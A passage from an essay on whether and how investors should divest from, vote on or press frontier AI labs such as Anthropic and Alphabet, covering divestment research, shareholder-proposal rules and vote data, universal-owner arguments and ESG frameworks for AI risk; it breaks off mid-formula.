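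Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) looked for such indirect effects in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, a report from Oxford University. They reviewed earlier campaigns, including those over tobacco and Darfur, to predict what would happen to coal, oil and gas companies. They expected the sales themselves to have little effect, because fossil fuel shares made up about 2% to 5% of the typical university endowment or public pension fund, and other investors would buy the shares these funds sold. Even in the tobacco campaign, only about 80 of the more than 1,000 organisations that might have sold substantial holdings had done so.

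They expected stigma to have a larger effect. A company with a bad name has trouble recruiting staff and keeping customers, and politicians find it easier to regulate. Restrictive laws followed almost every campaign they reviewed. But the evidence is a set of case histories, and it is difficult to know whether the campaign or the stigma came first, since people campaign against industries that the public has already begun to dislike.

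Stigma might work better against AI labs than against oil companies. A lab depends on a fairly small number of researchers who can easily find other work, and it can't replace them as quickly as it can replace a shareholder. Divestment would then matter mostly as a message to those researchers, so the fund would have to explain its reasons publicly. The Council used to do this in detail, which makes secrecy a bigger loss than it may appear.

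More expensive capital could even make a company behave worse. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), Hartzmark and Shue studied how greenhouse gas emissions at more than 3,000 large companies changed between 2002 and 2020 when raising money became harder or easier. Companies that already polluted heavily became dirtier when money was tight, because they put off cleaner investments and fell back on old methods that brought in cash quickly. Cheaper capital made almost no difference to the emissions of clean companies, many of which were insurers and other service firms with few emissions to cut.

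A lab short of money might likewise release a model early or cut back on safety research, which brings in little revenue. But the comparison holds only partly, because the most dangerous thing a lab does, training ever larger models, is also its biggest expense, while a cement maker's dirty method is the cheap one. Expensive capital might therefore slow a lab's progress while making it more careless with the models it already has. The emissions data can't show which effect would be stronger.

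### Selling or voting

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) uses a mathematical model to compare investors who sell their shares with investors who stay and vote. Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion, and a slower training schedule would cut its value by $10 billion but spare the public $50 billion of expected harm. Rosa owns $10,000 of its shares, so the slower schedule would cost her $200. If her vote decides the matter, she needs to care only very slightly about other people to accept that loss and prevent $50 billion of harm. If she sells, somebody who cares less buys her shares and the lab keeps its original schedule.

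In the model, voting produces the right result when diversified investors who care at least a little about others hold most of the votes. Selling generally doesn't, because the remaining investors gain from buying the shares at a discount.

Real companies often don't meet that condition. Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else on most matters, so Rosa's vote can't decide those matters. At other companies, fund managers cast many of the votes, and the savers whose money they invest may never hear about the question.

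An investor can also combine the two by threatening to sell. Norges Bank used to place some companies under observation, usually for four years, before deciding whether to exclude them. Of the 12 cases that ended between 2015 and 2025, two led to exclusion, and the Council was satisfied that the other ten companies no longer posed an unacceptable risk. Another 20 companies returned to the fund after exclusion. These figures suggest that companies can regain the fund's approval when they know what the objection is. They don't prove that the threat worked, because some companies may have sold the division that caused the trouble or changed for reasons of their own. A threat also has to be believable, and after November 2025 Microsoft has little reason to fear that Norway will sell.

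### The fall in September 2026

Shares in AI companies fell in September 2026 after Amodei and Altman called for slower development. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed at the time, so investors could react only by trading shares in other companies, such as those that sell chips or computing to the labs. No ethical campaign had asked them to sell. News of further incidents and pauses came out in the same weeks, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall their calls caused.

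Prices react differently to this kind of news because it changes what everybody expects a company to earn. Suppose a company makes $4 billion a year for its owners, and investors expect that profit to grow by 5% a year and want a 9% return. The company is then worth $4 billion ÷ (0.09 − 0.05) = $100 billion. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4.5%, it is worth $88.9 billion, a drop of 11%. If investors with a tenth of all the money boycott it instead, and its cost of capital rises by 0.04 percentage points as in the earlier example, it is worth $99 billion, a drop of 1%.

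In 2003, Graver's committee thought that one fund's trades would not move prices for long unless the market believed the fund knew something others didn't. That exception could apply to the people who run frontier AI labs, since hardly anyone is better informed about the technology. An ethical investor could have a little of the same influence by publishing its findings about a company, which would then matter more than the sale.

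Even a fall with real news behind it did not cut off the money, since investors rushed to buy Anthropic's shares two months later.

### Campaigns against AI companies

Divestment campaigns involving AI companies have so far mostly been about war. During the 2024 protests over Gaza, students at Columbia and other American universities asked their endowments to sell shares in companies including Amazon and Alphabet because of their cloud contracts with Israel, but Columbia refused. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have concentrated on other targets. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants governments to agree a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful models.

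Before November 2026, investors had hardly anything to sell, because the public could not buy shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Selling Microsoft or Alphabet shares over catastrophic risk would have been a blunt way to object to one part of their business. Anthropic's listing gives campaigners a company whose whole business is frontier AI and which disclosed the danger in its own filing. Research on earlier campaigns suggests that campaigners would achieve more by persuading a few well-known institutions to explain publicly why they won't own the shares than by trying to push down the price.

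### Selling even if it changes nothing

Some investors sell shares to avoid complicity, whether or not selling changes the company. Nagell's *Investor responsibility and Norway's Government Pension Fund* distinguishes an investor's duty to avoid complicity from the signal that its decisions send. Ødegaard's lecture slides on responsible investment, *Ansvarlig forvaltning* (2025), likewise list "there are certain companies I do not wish to support" separately from the claim that withholding capital changes companies. Evidence about share prices can refute that claim, but it has no bearing on an investor's wish not to support a company.

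Suppose Olav inherits shares in a company whose guards torture the inmates of a private prison. If he sells the shares, no prisoner is better off. Most of us would still think he shouldn't keep collecting the dividends.

But he still profits if he sells. If each share pays $5 a year and buyers want a 5% return, he can sell it for $100, which is what all its future dividends are worth today. He has taken his profit in advance. To avoid profiting from the torture, he would have to give the money away, ideally to the prisoners. Selling does end his stake in the prison's success. He no longer has a reason to hope that it stays full, and its managers no longer run it on his behalf. Graver's committee had this lasting connection in mind when it called ownership complicity.

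A critic could call this self-indulgent, because Olav feels better while the prisoners suffer as before, and he has given up a vote he might have used to help them. The criticism is fair if his vote could have helped, but he loses nothing useful by selling if a majority owner outvotes him every year.

The argument for selling is weaker for a frontier lab than for the prison, because nobody can reasonably defend torture, but informed people disagree about whether labs do wrong at all. This disagreement matters especially to a fund that belongs to a whole country, because no Norwegian can sell her own share of a holding, whether or not she objects to it. Graver's committee therefore wanted the rules to rest on what it called overlapping consensus, meaning shared judgements that people reach from different beliefs, such as that stealing is wrong.

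There is no such consensus about building AI that might be catastrophic. Under the committee's principle, the fund could keep its AI shares for now. But it would have good grounds to sell its shares in a lab that kept training a model after losing control of it, because few Norwegians would want to own that company, whether or not the sale affected its share price.

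## Shareholder votes on AI

An investor who keeps shares in an AI company can try to change it by voting at its annual meeting. In the United States, this usually means voting on a shareholder proposal, a short resolution that one shareholder writes and all shareholders vote on. Zepralka, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Proxy Season*, counted 20 proposals about AI at American companies in 2026, up from 12 in 2024. None of those that came to a vote won a majority, and median support in 2026 was about 10%. Investors who keep their shares and lose these votes every year have to ask whether voting was enough to avoid complicity.

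### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

Since 1942 a federal regulation, now called Rule 14a-8, has let shareholders put proposals into a company's proxy statement, which lists the matters they will vote on. A shareholder who has owned the stock for only a year needs $25,000 worth to file a proposal, according to Minerva Analytics' *Eliminating Environmental and Social* (2025), and longer-term owners need less. Elena, with her 12 Anthropic shares, would not qualify. Investors who first bought shares in Anthropic's offering cannot file a proposal before November 2027, however many they hold.

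The company sends the proposal out, so a shareholder such as an order of nuns can put a question to millions of others at almost no cost. The vote is normally advisory, so the directors may ignore it even if the proposal wins. A company may also refuse to repeat a proposal that received less than 5% of the vote after one vote, 15% after two or 25% after three.

A company can leave a shareholder's proposal out of its proxy statement for reasons listed in the rule, for example that the proposal concerns ordinary business. It must notify the shareholder and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, at least 80 days before it files the statement. Until 2025 the SEC's staff would then say whether they agreed, and both sides generally treated the answer as final.

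On 17 November 2025 the staff stopped judging nearly all of these disputes, citing a shortage of resources after a government shutdown. For the 2026 season a company only had to state that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, and the staff would reply that they would not object, without checking the claim. By the time Zepralka and colleagues wrote, companies had sent in about 191 notices and received 158 of these letters. On 14 August 2026 the staff stopped replying at all, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

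Companies overall did not exclude many more proposals than before, but the change mattered at Amazon. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed about five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote, as Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports. Shareholders can sue over an exclusion, and they filed six such lawsuits that season. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) reports that three ended in settlements, one went in the shareholder's favor, and two went largely in the companies' favor. AT&T, for instance, agreed to include a proposal on workforce diversity soon after several New York pension funds sued. Pension funds can afford to sue more easily than filers such as orders of nuns.

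In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority, and that state law and each company's own documents should decide whether shareholders can put proposals in the company's proxy statement. Without that right, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting but would generally have to send out their own materials to win votes, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) reports that a proposal missing from that year's proxy statement got 8,959 votes, while one included in it got 3.9 billion.

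The SEC is unlikely to finish in time to affect the 2027 season. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) was still urging investors on 1 December to lobby Congress against the plan. Microsoft has promised to keep the current ownership thresholds for a year whatever the SEC does. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reports that Microsoft made the promise at the request of Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that also files proposals about AI.

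### What shareholders voted on

The table lists recent votes on proposals about AI, or about the data centres and cloud services behind it, at four companies that build or finance frontier models. Microsoft's figures come from its own filing, *Form 8-K* (2025). Alphabet's come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which uses the official count. The other two companies' figures come from Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

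| Company | What the proposal was about | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Data centres in countries with poor human rights records | 27.5% (2025) |
| Microsoft | Whether its human rights checks work | 26.3% (2025) |
| Microsoft | Oversight of the data that AI uses | 13.4% (2025) |
| Microsoft | AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% (2025) |
| Microsoft | Censorship in generative AI | 0.7% (2025) |
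| Amazon | Effect of AI and data centres on its climate targets | 20.1% (2025), 18.4% (2026) |
| Amazon | An advisory council on AI to represent workers | 0.001% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Oversight of the data that AI uses | 12.3% (2025), 12.2% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Misinformation that AI generates | 9.3% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Climate goals, given the electricity its data centres need | 7.3% (2026) |
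| Alphabet | Making the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% (2026) |
| Alphabet | Water use in AI development | 1.5% (2026) |
| Meta | Oversight of the data that AI uses | 9.9% (2025), 10.2% (2026) |
| Meta | Effect of AI and data centres on its climate targets | 6.9% (2026) |

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The workers' council proposal at Amazon lowers the 2026 average a little. Its very low vote suggests that someone raised it at the meeting and that Amazon had left it off the ballot it sent out.

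Five of the 14 proposals concern energy, climate or water, three concern data, two concern misinformation or censorship, two concern human rights, and two concern who should oversee AI or advise on it. None addresses catastrophic risk. Zepralka and colleagues' survey of the 2026 season also mentions privacy, military uses and jobs, but not losing control of AI.

One reason is who files the proposals. Religious, union-linked and other values-based investors filed six of Alphabet's ten shareholder proposals in 2026, and conservative groups filed the other four. These groups were campaigning on climate, privacy or censorship before ChatGPT was released, and they have carried the same causes over to AI. The rule also makes modest requests harder to exclude. A company could probably exclude a proposal to stop training models above a certain size, on the ground that it micromanages the business,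 but it would find it much harder to exclude a request for a report on how the board decides whether a model is safe enough to train.

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta held their 2026 meetings in late May and early June, before the labs disclosed that summer's break-ins and before Amodei called for a slowdown. Shareholders will first be able to respond at the 2027 meetings.

The proposal most relevant to catastrophic risk was probably the one to add AI oversight to the duties of Alphabet's audit committee, because a committee responsible for AI would have to consider AI's worst dangers. It received 3.7% of the vote. Glass Lewis says support was low because investors are reluctant to override a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution, and because they may think audit committees already have too much to do.

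### Without the founders' votes

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can defeat any shareholder proposal because they control 52.7% of the votes. The company has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Insiders own almost all of the Class B shares, which make up 6.9% of the company's shares but carry 58.9% of the votes.

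Alphabet does not publish results by class, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how everyone else voted by assuming that every Class B share sided with the board. For the proposal on data, the calculation goes like this:

1. Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes, of which 1,511 million were for the proposal and 10,807 million against. The rest abstained.
2. Class B accounts for 8,358 million of the votes against.
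3. That leaves 4,012 million votes from Class A, with the same 1,511 million in favour.
4. Support among outside shareholders was therefore 1,511 ÷ 4,012, or about 38%, three times the official figure.

Support among outside shareholders depends on who counts as an insider. Directors and executives own 92.2% of the Class B shares. Excluding only their votes, and counting the other Class B holders as outsiders, lowers support to about 32%.

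On either estimate, the proposal still fails, as does every other AI proposal on Alphabet's ballot. The founders' votes widened the margins of defeat but didn't change the outcomes. Their votes did decide the proposal to give every share one vote, which received 31% support in the official results and an estimated 96% among outsiders by the same method.

The founders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. The data proposal won 12.2% in its second vote, short of the 15% it needed to return to the ballot. Alphabet could therefore leave it off the 2027 ballot, although about a third or more of outside shareholders supported it.

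Shareholder proposals sometimes win a majority of outside investors' votes. At Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces, 56% of investors other than insiders voted for a human rights impact assessment, according to a nun whose congregation filed the proposal. Her claim appears in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

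### How the big fund managers voted

Company filings show how many votes a proposal got but not who cast them. The totals can still rule out some ways the largest managers could have voted. BlackRock, Alphabet's largest disclosed outside shareholder, had 2.5% of the votes, or about 355 million. The proposal on water got 185 million votes in total, so BlackRock can't have cast all of its votes for it. The audit committee proposal got 461 million, so if BlackRock had backed it in full, only about 106 million votes would have come from other shareholders.

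Reuters reports that major fund firms have been giving less support to many shareholder resolutions on subjects such as climate and pay. They have also become more careful about how they talk to companies. In February 2025 SEC staff changed their guidance, so a large passive investor that presses a company's managers too hard may have to file the more demanding disclosures meant for investors who seek control. Smaller investment firms can be just as unsympathetic to shareholder proposals. Brewin Dolphin, a British wealth manager, appears to have voted against every AI proposal in a list that matches Alphabet's 2026 ballot.

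A manager can defend such votes. Alphabet told shareholders that its existing reports and policies already covered the subjects of most of the proposals, and a manager who agrees has no reason to ask for another report. But this defence works only if the manager has read the reports and found them adequate, and savers could reasonably ask to see that assessment.

### What companies did afterwards

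Failed proposals have led to few publicly visible changes. Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025, eight months before the vote on AI oversight, and then cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal. The committee met once in 2025. Shareholder pressure may have contributed to its creation, or the board may have wanted it anyway.

The two human rights proposals put to Microsoft's shareholders in December 2025 won more than a quarter of the vote. In June 2026 the company promised stricter checks, but Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains that Microsoft's report does not explain its methods or set deadlines. Microsoft took its most important step, disabling services to the Israeli military unit, ten weeks before the vote.

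The 2027 season begins with Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026. AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) lists four shareholder proposals, on climate disclosure, human rights checks, data operations in conflict areas, and separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive. The board opposes all four, and again none addresses catastrophic risk. The filers of the human rights proposal together hold more than $300 million of shares, compared with $80 million the year before. Chesser's group has filed proposals at Procter & Gamble and Oracle asking them to protect shareholders' right to file, as Microsoft has. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta will not publish their ballots until spring.

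### Leaving it to the directors

Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, thinks shareholder meetings are the wrong place for such questions. In October 2025 he said that environmental and social proposals "epitomised the politicisation of shareholder meetings". He argued that they often concern matters of little importance to the business and almost always win even less support than other proposals, yet take up a great deal of managers' time.

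His argument is in some ways stronger for AI safety than for climate. Directors can read confidential test results and question the researchers, while a shareholder with $25,000 of stock can do neither. Directors also answer for the company as a whole, whereas shareholders who file proposals want different things, and a board that tried to please them all would have no consistent policy. In the same year, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal about AI oversight from the United Church of Canada's pension plan and one about politicised content moderation submitted on behalf of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

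But an advisory vote leaves the decision with the directors. Most of the proposals in the table ask for a report, so the board can still do what it likes as long as it explains itself. AI is also a major issue for these companies. Alphabet's capital spending rose 74% in 2025 to $91.4 billion, and several of the proposals it faced included arguments about data centres. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders have enough votes to choose the directors, so leaving a question to the board largely means leaving it to the founders.

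Atkins is right, though his critics tend to pass over the point, that a majority of shareholders has no special authority to decide how much danger everyone else should face, because shareholders, like Maria, can gain from a bet that harms the public. That is a reason for governments to set the limits, but it doesn't justify stopping an investor from asking how a board makes its decisions when no government has set any.

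### When voting is enough

Voting doesn't undo an investor's other contributions to a lab, though investors who keep their shares often say that it meets their responsibility. A vote does use the power that a share gives, which is more than many owners do. But suppose Anna has lent Ben her car, and she phones to ask him to slow down, and he refuses. She was right to phone, but the call doesn't excuse her if she fills the tank and lends him the car again the next morning. An investor who votes for a safety report in June and buys the lab's newly issued shares in July is doing much the same. An investor who bought existing shares years ago and buys no new ones has less to answer for, so the vote is a larger part of what we should judge.

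Engagement gives an investor leverage when the company has something to lose by refusing. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It reports the SEC's complaint that many proposals are withdrawn, which suggests that filers use proposals to bargain for a compromise. If so, a list of failed votes understates what proposals achieve, because the successful ones may never reach the ballot.

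Investors can also use engagement as a cover for doing nothing. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, they cast 1,337 million votes for the report on human rights checks. The least popular director, Hugh Johnston, had 438 million votes against him. So at most a third of the shares that backed the report can have opposed him, and fewer still any other director. Some investors may have thought the directors were doing well in other respects, but the investors behind most of the votes for the report also helped re-elect directors who had advised them to vote against it.

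An outsider can usually tell whether an investor is seriously pressing a company by looking at what the investor asked for and what happened next. A statement like "We discussed responsible AI with management" commits nobody to anything. A company can visibly fail to meet a specific request, such as having outside evaluators test its monitoring software by a set date before the next large training run. The investor should also have said what it will do if the company fails.

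The insurance company with 0.5% of the lab, for example, could set a date for such tests in its letter to the board. If the board refused, it could file a proposal with other shareholders and announce its vote early, so others have time to follow. If the proposal lost, it could vote against the directors responsible for safety and refuse to buy the lab's new shares or bonds. After that, it could sell and publish its reasons. Others could then learn something from the sale, because the insurer would have a record of what it had asked for and how the lab had answered.

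How long each stage should take depends on the danger. An investor who wants better figures on water use can reasonably take several years to seek them. A 90-day training run, however, can begin and end between two annual meetings, so the insurer would have to skip the shareholder proposal and speak publicly within weeks.

Refiling a failed proposal is also more useful at some companies than at others. At Microsoft, where every share has one vote, support for the human rights report could grow until the board felt it had to respond, which is a good reason to file again. At Alphabet, support for equal voting was 30.7% in 2023 and 31.1% in 2026, and nearly all the outside shareholders already agree. They can record their objection by voting again, but they can't realistically win. An investor that objects to how Alphabet builds AI should still vote, since voting takes almost no effort, but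 it can't keep citing that vote as its reason for holding the shares.

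## Diversified owners and investor frameworks for AI

Many of Alphabet and Microsoft's voting shareholders also own shares in nearly every other large company. If an AI lab caused a disaster, they would lose money on their shares in banks, airlines and supermarkets, even if they had already sold their shares in the lab. Economists and lawyers call such an investor a universal owner. Some argue that universal owners have a financial reason to restrain dangerous companies, so a pension fund could make AI safer by serving its savers' financial interests.

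### Owning a slice of everything

In *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism*, Hawley and Williams (1997) report that by the 1990s, pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions that invest other people's money owned more than half of the shares in the 1,000 largest American companies. In their later book, *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*, they call these institutions universal owners because they hold a stake in a broad cross-section of the economy. In *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics*, Hawley (2011) also counts Norway's oil fund and some other state funds as universal owners. He thinks the long-term interests of universal owners largely coincide with those of the whole economy.

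Most company law assumes that shareholders want each company to earn as much as it can. Hansen and Lott pointed out in the 1990s that this assumption is wrong for diversified shareholders when companies harm one another, because what one holding gains another may lose. Such shareholders want the highest value for the whole portfolio.

*Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon 2021) applies the idea to climate change. An owner should want a company to stop causing harm if the owner would lose less on that company than it would gain on its other holdings. In Condon's example, BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and their shares fall by a fifth. BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on the two companies, but according to a standard climate model, the cut would spare its other holdings $9.7 billion of damage. Condon admits that the example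 is oversimplified, since other oil producers might pump more.

### A fund that owns 1% of everything

Suppose the world's listed companies are worth $100 trillion, including $20 trillion for AI labs and their main suppliers. A fund owns 1% of every company, so its shares are worth $1 trillion. It wants every lab to let outsiders test each model for six months before training a larger one.

1. The delay would lower the value of the AI companies by $200 billion, so the fund would lose $2 billion.
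2. An AI accident that shut down payment systems and power grids for months might destroy $30 trillion of value at the other companies.
3. If the tests made such an accident one percentage point less likely, they would avert an expected loss of $300 billion, of which the fund's share is $3 billion.
4. The fund therefore gains $1 billion.

The figures are invented, and the result depends on the third step. The fund gains only if the tests lower the chance of an accident by more than two-thirds of a percentage point, a difference nobody can measure. The result also depends on what else an investor owns.

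| Investor | Share of the AI companies | Share of the others | Cost of the tests | Expected loss averted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal owner | 1% | 1% | $2 billion | $3 billion | Gains $1 billion |
| Technology fund | 2% | 0.25% | $4 billion | $0.75 billion | Loses $3.25 billion |
| Founder who owns only AI shares | 5% | 0 | $10 billion | 0 | Loses $10 billion |
| Fund that has sold its AI shares | 0 | 1% | 0 | $3 billion | Gains $3 billion |

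The fund that sold its AI shares has the most to gain from the tests, but it can no longer vote. A worried universal owner therefore has a reason to keep its shares, provided that it votes them.

A universal owner also has less reason than other shareholders to care which lab wins the race. If Microsoft stops to run tests and loses $10 billion of business to Alphabet as a result, a fund that owns 1% of both is no worse off. Lab leaders say they can't slow down alone because their rivals would overtake them, but that wouldn't hurt the returns of an investor who owns the rivals too. However, the investor can't own rivals that belong to foreign governments or are private, as OpenAI still was when Anthropic listed.

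### Waiting for others to act

A fund that would gain $1 billion from the tests may still do nothing to bring them about. Suppose a campaign would cost the fund $20 million in staff and lawyers, and the fund's support would raise the chance of success by one percentage point. The fund's expected gain is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, which is less than it would spend. All shareholders together would gain $100 billion from the tests, but each does better if somebody else pays for the campaign.

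The firm that manages the fund has even less reason to act, because the gain belongs to the savers. If the firm charges 0.05% a year, an extra $1 billion in the fund brings it $500,000 a year, and few managers would spend $20 million of their own money for a small chance of earning that.

Investors can reduce this problem by sharing the cost. If ten such funds split the $20 million and together raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, each pays $2 million and expects to gain $100 million. Condon thinks large institutions have good reason to cooperate because their portfolios are similar. By 2019, 360 investors with $34 trillion had joined Climate Action 100+, a coalition that presses companies to cut emissions.

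Cooperation among owners has its own dangers. Condon warns that if big shareholders made all the oil companies produce less, oil prices would rise and the companies would keep the extra money. If shareholders likewise made every AI lab slow down at once, customers might pay more for older models, and competition authorities could reasonably ask whether safety was the real purpose. Condon also doubts that unelected fund managers should make such decisions for the whole economy.

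### Three limits

*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) gives three reasons to expect little from universal owners on climate change. All three are relevant to AI, though not equally.

First, diversified owners have little influence over many of the companies that matter. Tallarita examined 253 listed coal, oil and gas companies and estimated that firms in which insiders own more than 5% of the shares make up two-thirds of the group by value. This objection is at least as strong for AI, because founders can outvote everybody else on most matters at Anthropic and on everything at Alphabet. But *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) points out that a founder with that much power can also change a company quickly if persuaded.

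Second, a portfolio's value reflects only part of the harm. It leaves out losses to people and small firms, except where those losses reduce the profits of large companies. It also leaves out most losses in the poorer half of the world. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provide only 8% of the revenue of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds.

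Suppose instead that an accident would destroy $10 trillion of value at listed companies and do another $50 trillion of harm to households, small firms and public services. Reducing its probability by one percentage point is then worth $600 billion to society, three times what the tests cost. But only $100 billion of that goes to listed companies. The fund gains $1 billion and pays $2 billion, so it should vote against the tests if it considers only returns.

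Tallarita adds that investors care too little about the distant future. A fund with 1% of the world economy would pay up to $809 million today to prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2150 if it discounted the future at 2% a year, roughly the rate experts recommend for climate damage. At 7%, which is closer to the rate the stock market uses, it would pay about $2 million. This point is much weaker for AI, because many of the warnings concern the next ten years. A dollar of damage five years from now is worth 91 cents today at 2% and 71 cents at 7%, so even a fund using the higher rate would take it seriously.

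Third, a firm that manages many funds can't act in the interest of all of them. Tallarita estimated that many of the index funds with the biggest stakes in Exxon would lose money from a climate measure that helped the stock market as a whole. The technology fund in the table has the same conflict with the universal owner, and one company may well manage both.

Another difficulty, which applies to AI more than to coal, is that universal owners also profit when AI makes their other companies more productive. If a six-month delay cost those companies $150 billion in savings from better models, the tests would cost $350 billion in total, and the fund would lose $500 million even under the original assumption of a $30 trillion accident. A universal owner could therefore conclude that it should press the labs to go faster.

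Tallarita worries that people who trust index funds to solve a problem may stop demanding laws that would solve it. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, replied to an early draft of Tallarita's article that if politicians won't fight climate change, BlackRock will probably do something anyway. That reply is tempting for AI too, since the American president calls AI's danger a hoax. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, also doubts that such stewardship campaigns would leave diversified investors better off after accounting for the practical obstacles, and she asks whether these investors have better tools.

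### The loss that no portfolio can price

These calculations leave out human extinction, for the same reason that the risk of extinction doesn't lower Anthropic's share price. If the fund considers only futures in which its savers are alive to spend their pensions, then tests that reduce the risk of extinction count only as a $2 billion loss.

The fund could instead treat extinction as the loss of the whole $100 trillion market. Making it one percentage point less likely would then be worth $1 trillion, five times the cost of the tests. But this method values the 8 billion people who would die at $12,500 each. If the tests lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, the fund would oppose them because their $100 billion benefit would be less than their $200 billion cost. Yet they would save 8 million lives in expectation at $25,000 each, which is cheap by any ordinary standard.

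The financial motive still helps when the same precaution prevents both ordinary disasters and the worst one. A fund worried about a month-long internet failure has reason to want labs to monitor their models closely, and that monitoring may also catch a model that could do far worse. But the financial motive gives the fund no reason to pay for a precaution that matters only in the worst case.

### What investors' frameworks measure

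Many funds judge companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria, such as carbon emissions, working conditions and board independence. ESG funds invested heavily in technology because it was profitable and emitted little carbon. By November 2023, funds with an explicit ESG objective held more in technology than in any other sector, according to Bloomberg's *‘AI Blowback’ Angst Grips ESG Fund Managers Who Bet Big on Tech*. Savers who had chosen a fund for its ethics therefore had substantial investments in AI companies. An analyst at BNP Paribas's fund management arm told Bloomberg, "We don't have tools or methodology to quantify the risk."

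*Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-part framework that researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the fund manager Alphinity developed to help investors assess companies' use of AI. The investor first looks up how companies in a given industry use AI and how much those uses could affect people and the environment. Ten indicators then help the investor judge how well a company governs its AI, and a longer set of questions covers particular risks in depth. The researchers interviewed 28 companies. About a third of those they invited declined, some because they had little experience with AI.

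The framework's 12 topics include greenhouse gases, diversity, human rights, jobs, privacy and board oversight, but not catastrophic risk. Health and safety covers injury prevention, and AI safety appears under customers and community as a possible source of reputational damage. This suits a bank or a mining company that uses AI, but a frontier lab with an attentive board, a published policy and regular reports could do well on all the governance topics while training a model that its own researchers feared.

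Large investors have mostly asked companies for good governance. In 2023 the manager of Norway's oil fund told boards to get serious about AI's "severe and uncharted" risks, Bloomberg reported. Those words cover catastrophe, but a board can agree that a risk is severe and change nothing. The manager has also had less leverage over boards since Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions.

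The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed network of investors, argued in a 2011 report that large investors are universal owners and should act on environmental damage in their own financial interest. Its members have been slower to decide what they want from AI companies. Ben Caldecott, an Oxford researcher who co-wrote a 2013 report on fossil fuel divestment, attended the PRI's annual conference in October 2026. In *What do investors believe about AI?* (2026), he recalls many calls for AI policies and closer oversight but very little about what those policies should contain.

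Caldecott makes a similar complaint about a statement that investors with more than $11 trillion issued the same month. The investors expect companies to publish AI principles, put the board in charge, show that they carry out their policies, and assess the effects. He thinks the statement is important but objects that it takes no position on the questions that divide investors. A lab could meet all four expectations and still decide that a 5% chance of disaster was acceptable.

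Caldecott's own project, Silicon Boundaries, comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk. Oxford researchers run it with Theia Finance Labs, and it centres on a "safe operating space" for AI. Above the space's upper limits, the harm from AI destabilising society outweighs its benefits. Below the space, people miss out on benefits, and investors lose money on data centres that nobody needs. Training workers or regulating AI well can enlarge the space, so an investor can ask whether a given company enlarges or shrinks it. In the project's draft assessment, Anthropic directly affects at least 20 of 45 boundaries.

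In October 2026 the project also published 15 questions for investors, each with two possible answers. Five are about frontier AI, including whether progress should slow down and whether labs should submit to independent audits. Caldecott's team used the likely answers to define seven types of investor. For example, "safety first" investors worry most about catastrophe and loss of control, while "growth first" investors worry most about moving too slowly.

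The questions are useful because a fund has to commit to a position to answer them. If a pension fund writes that it wants independent audits and then votes against them at Alphabet, its members can see the contradiction. But the questions don't determine which position is right, and a "growth first" fund could use them to write a consistent policy of urging labs to move faster. Seven technology companies make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index, so a fund that tracks the index has a large stake in the outcome of AI development even if it has no written view.

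### Making danger expensive

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) would rather change prices than rely on investors' principles. They regard unmeasured AI risk as a market failure, since companies don't know what losses their systems might cause and don't pay for the harm to others. They propose correcting this with insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' checks on companies, all of which depend on standardised disclosure. They don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

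They start from a formula for what an investment is worth to somebody who dislikes uncertainty:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

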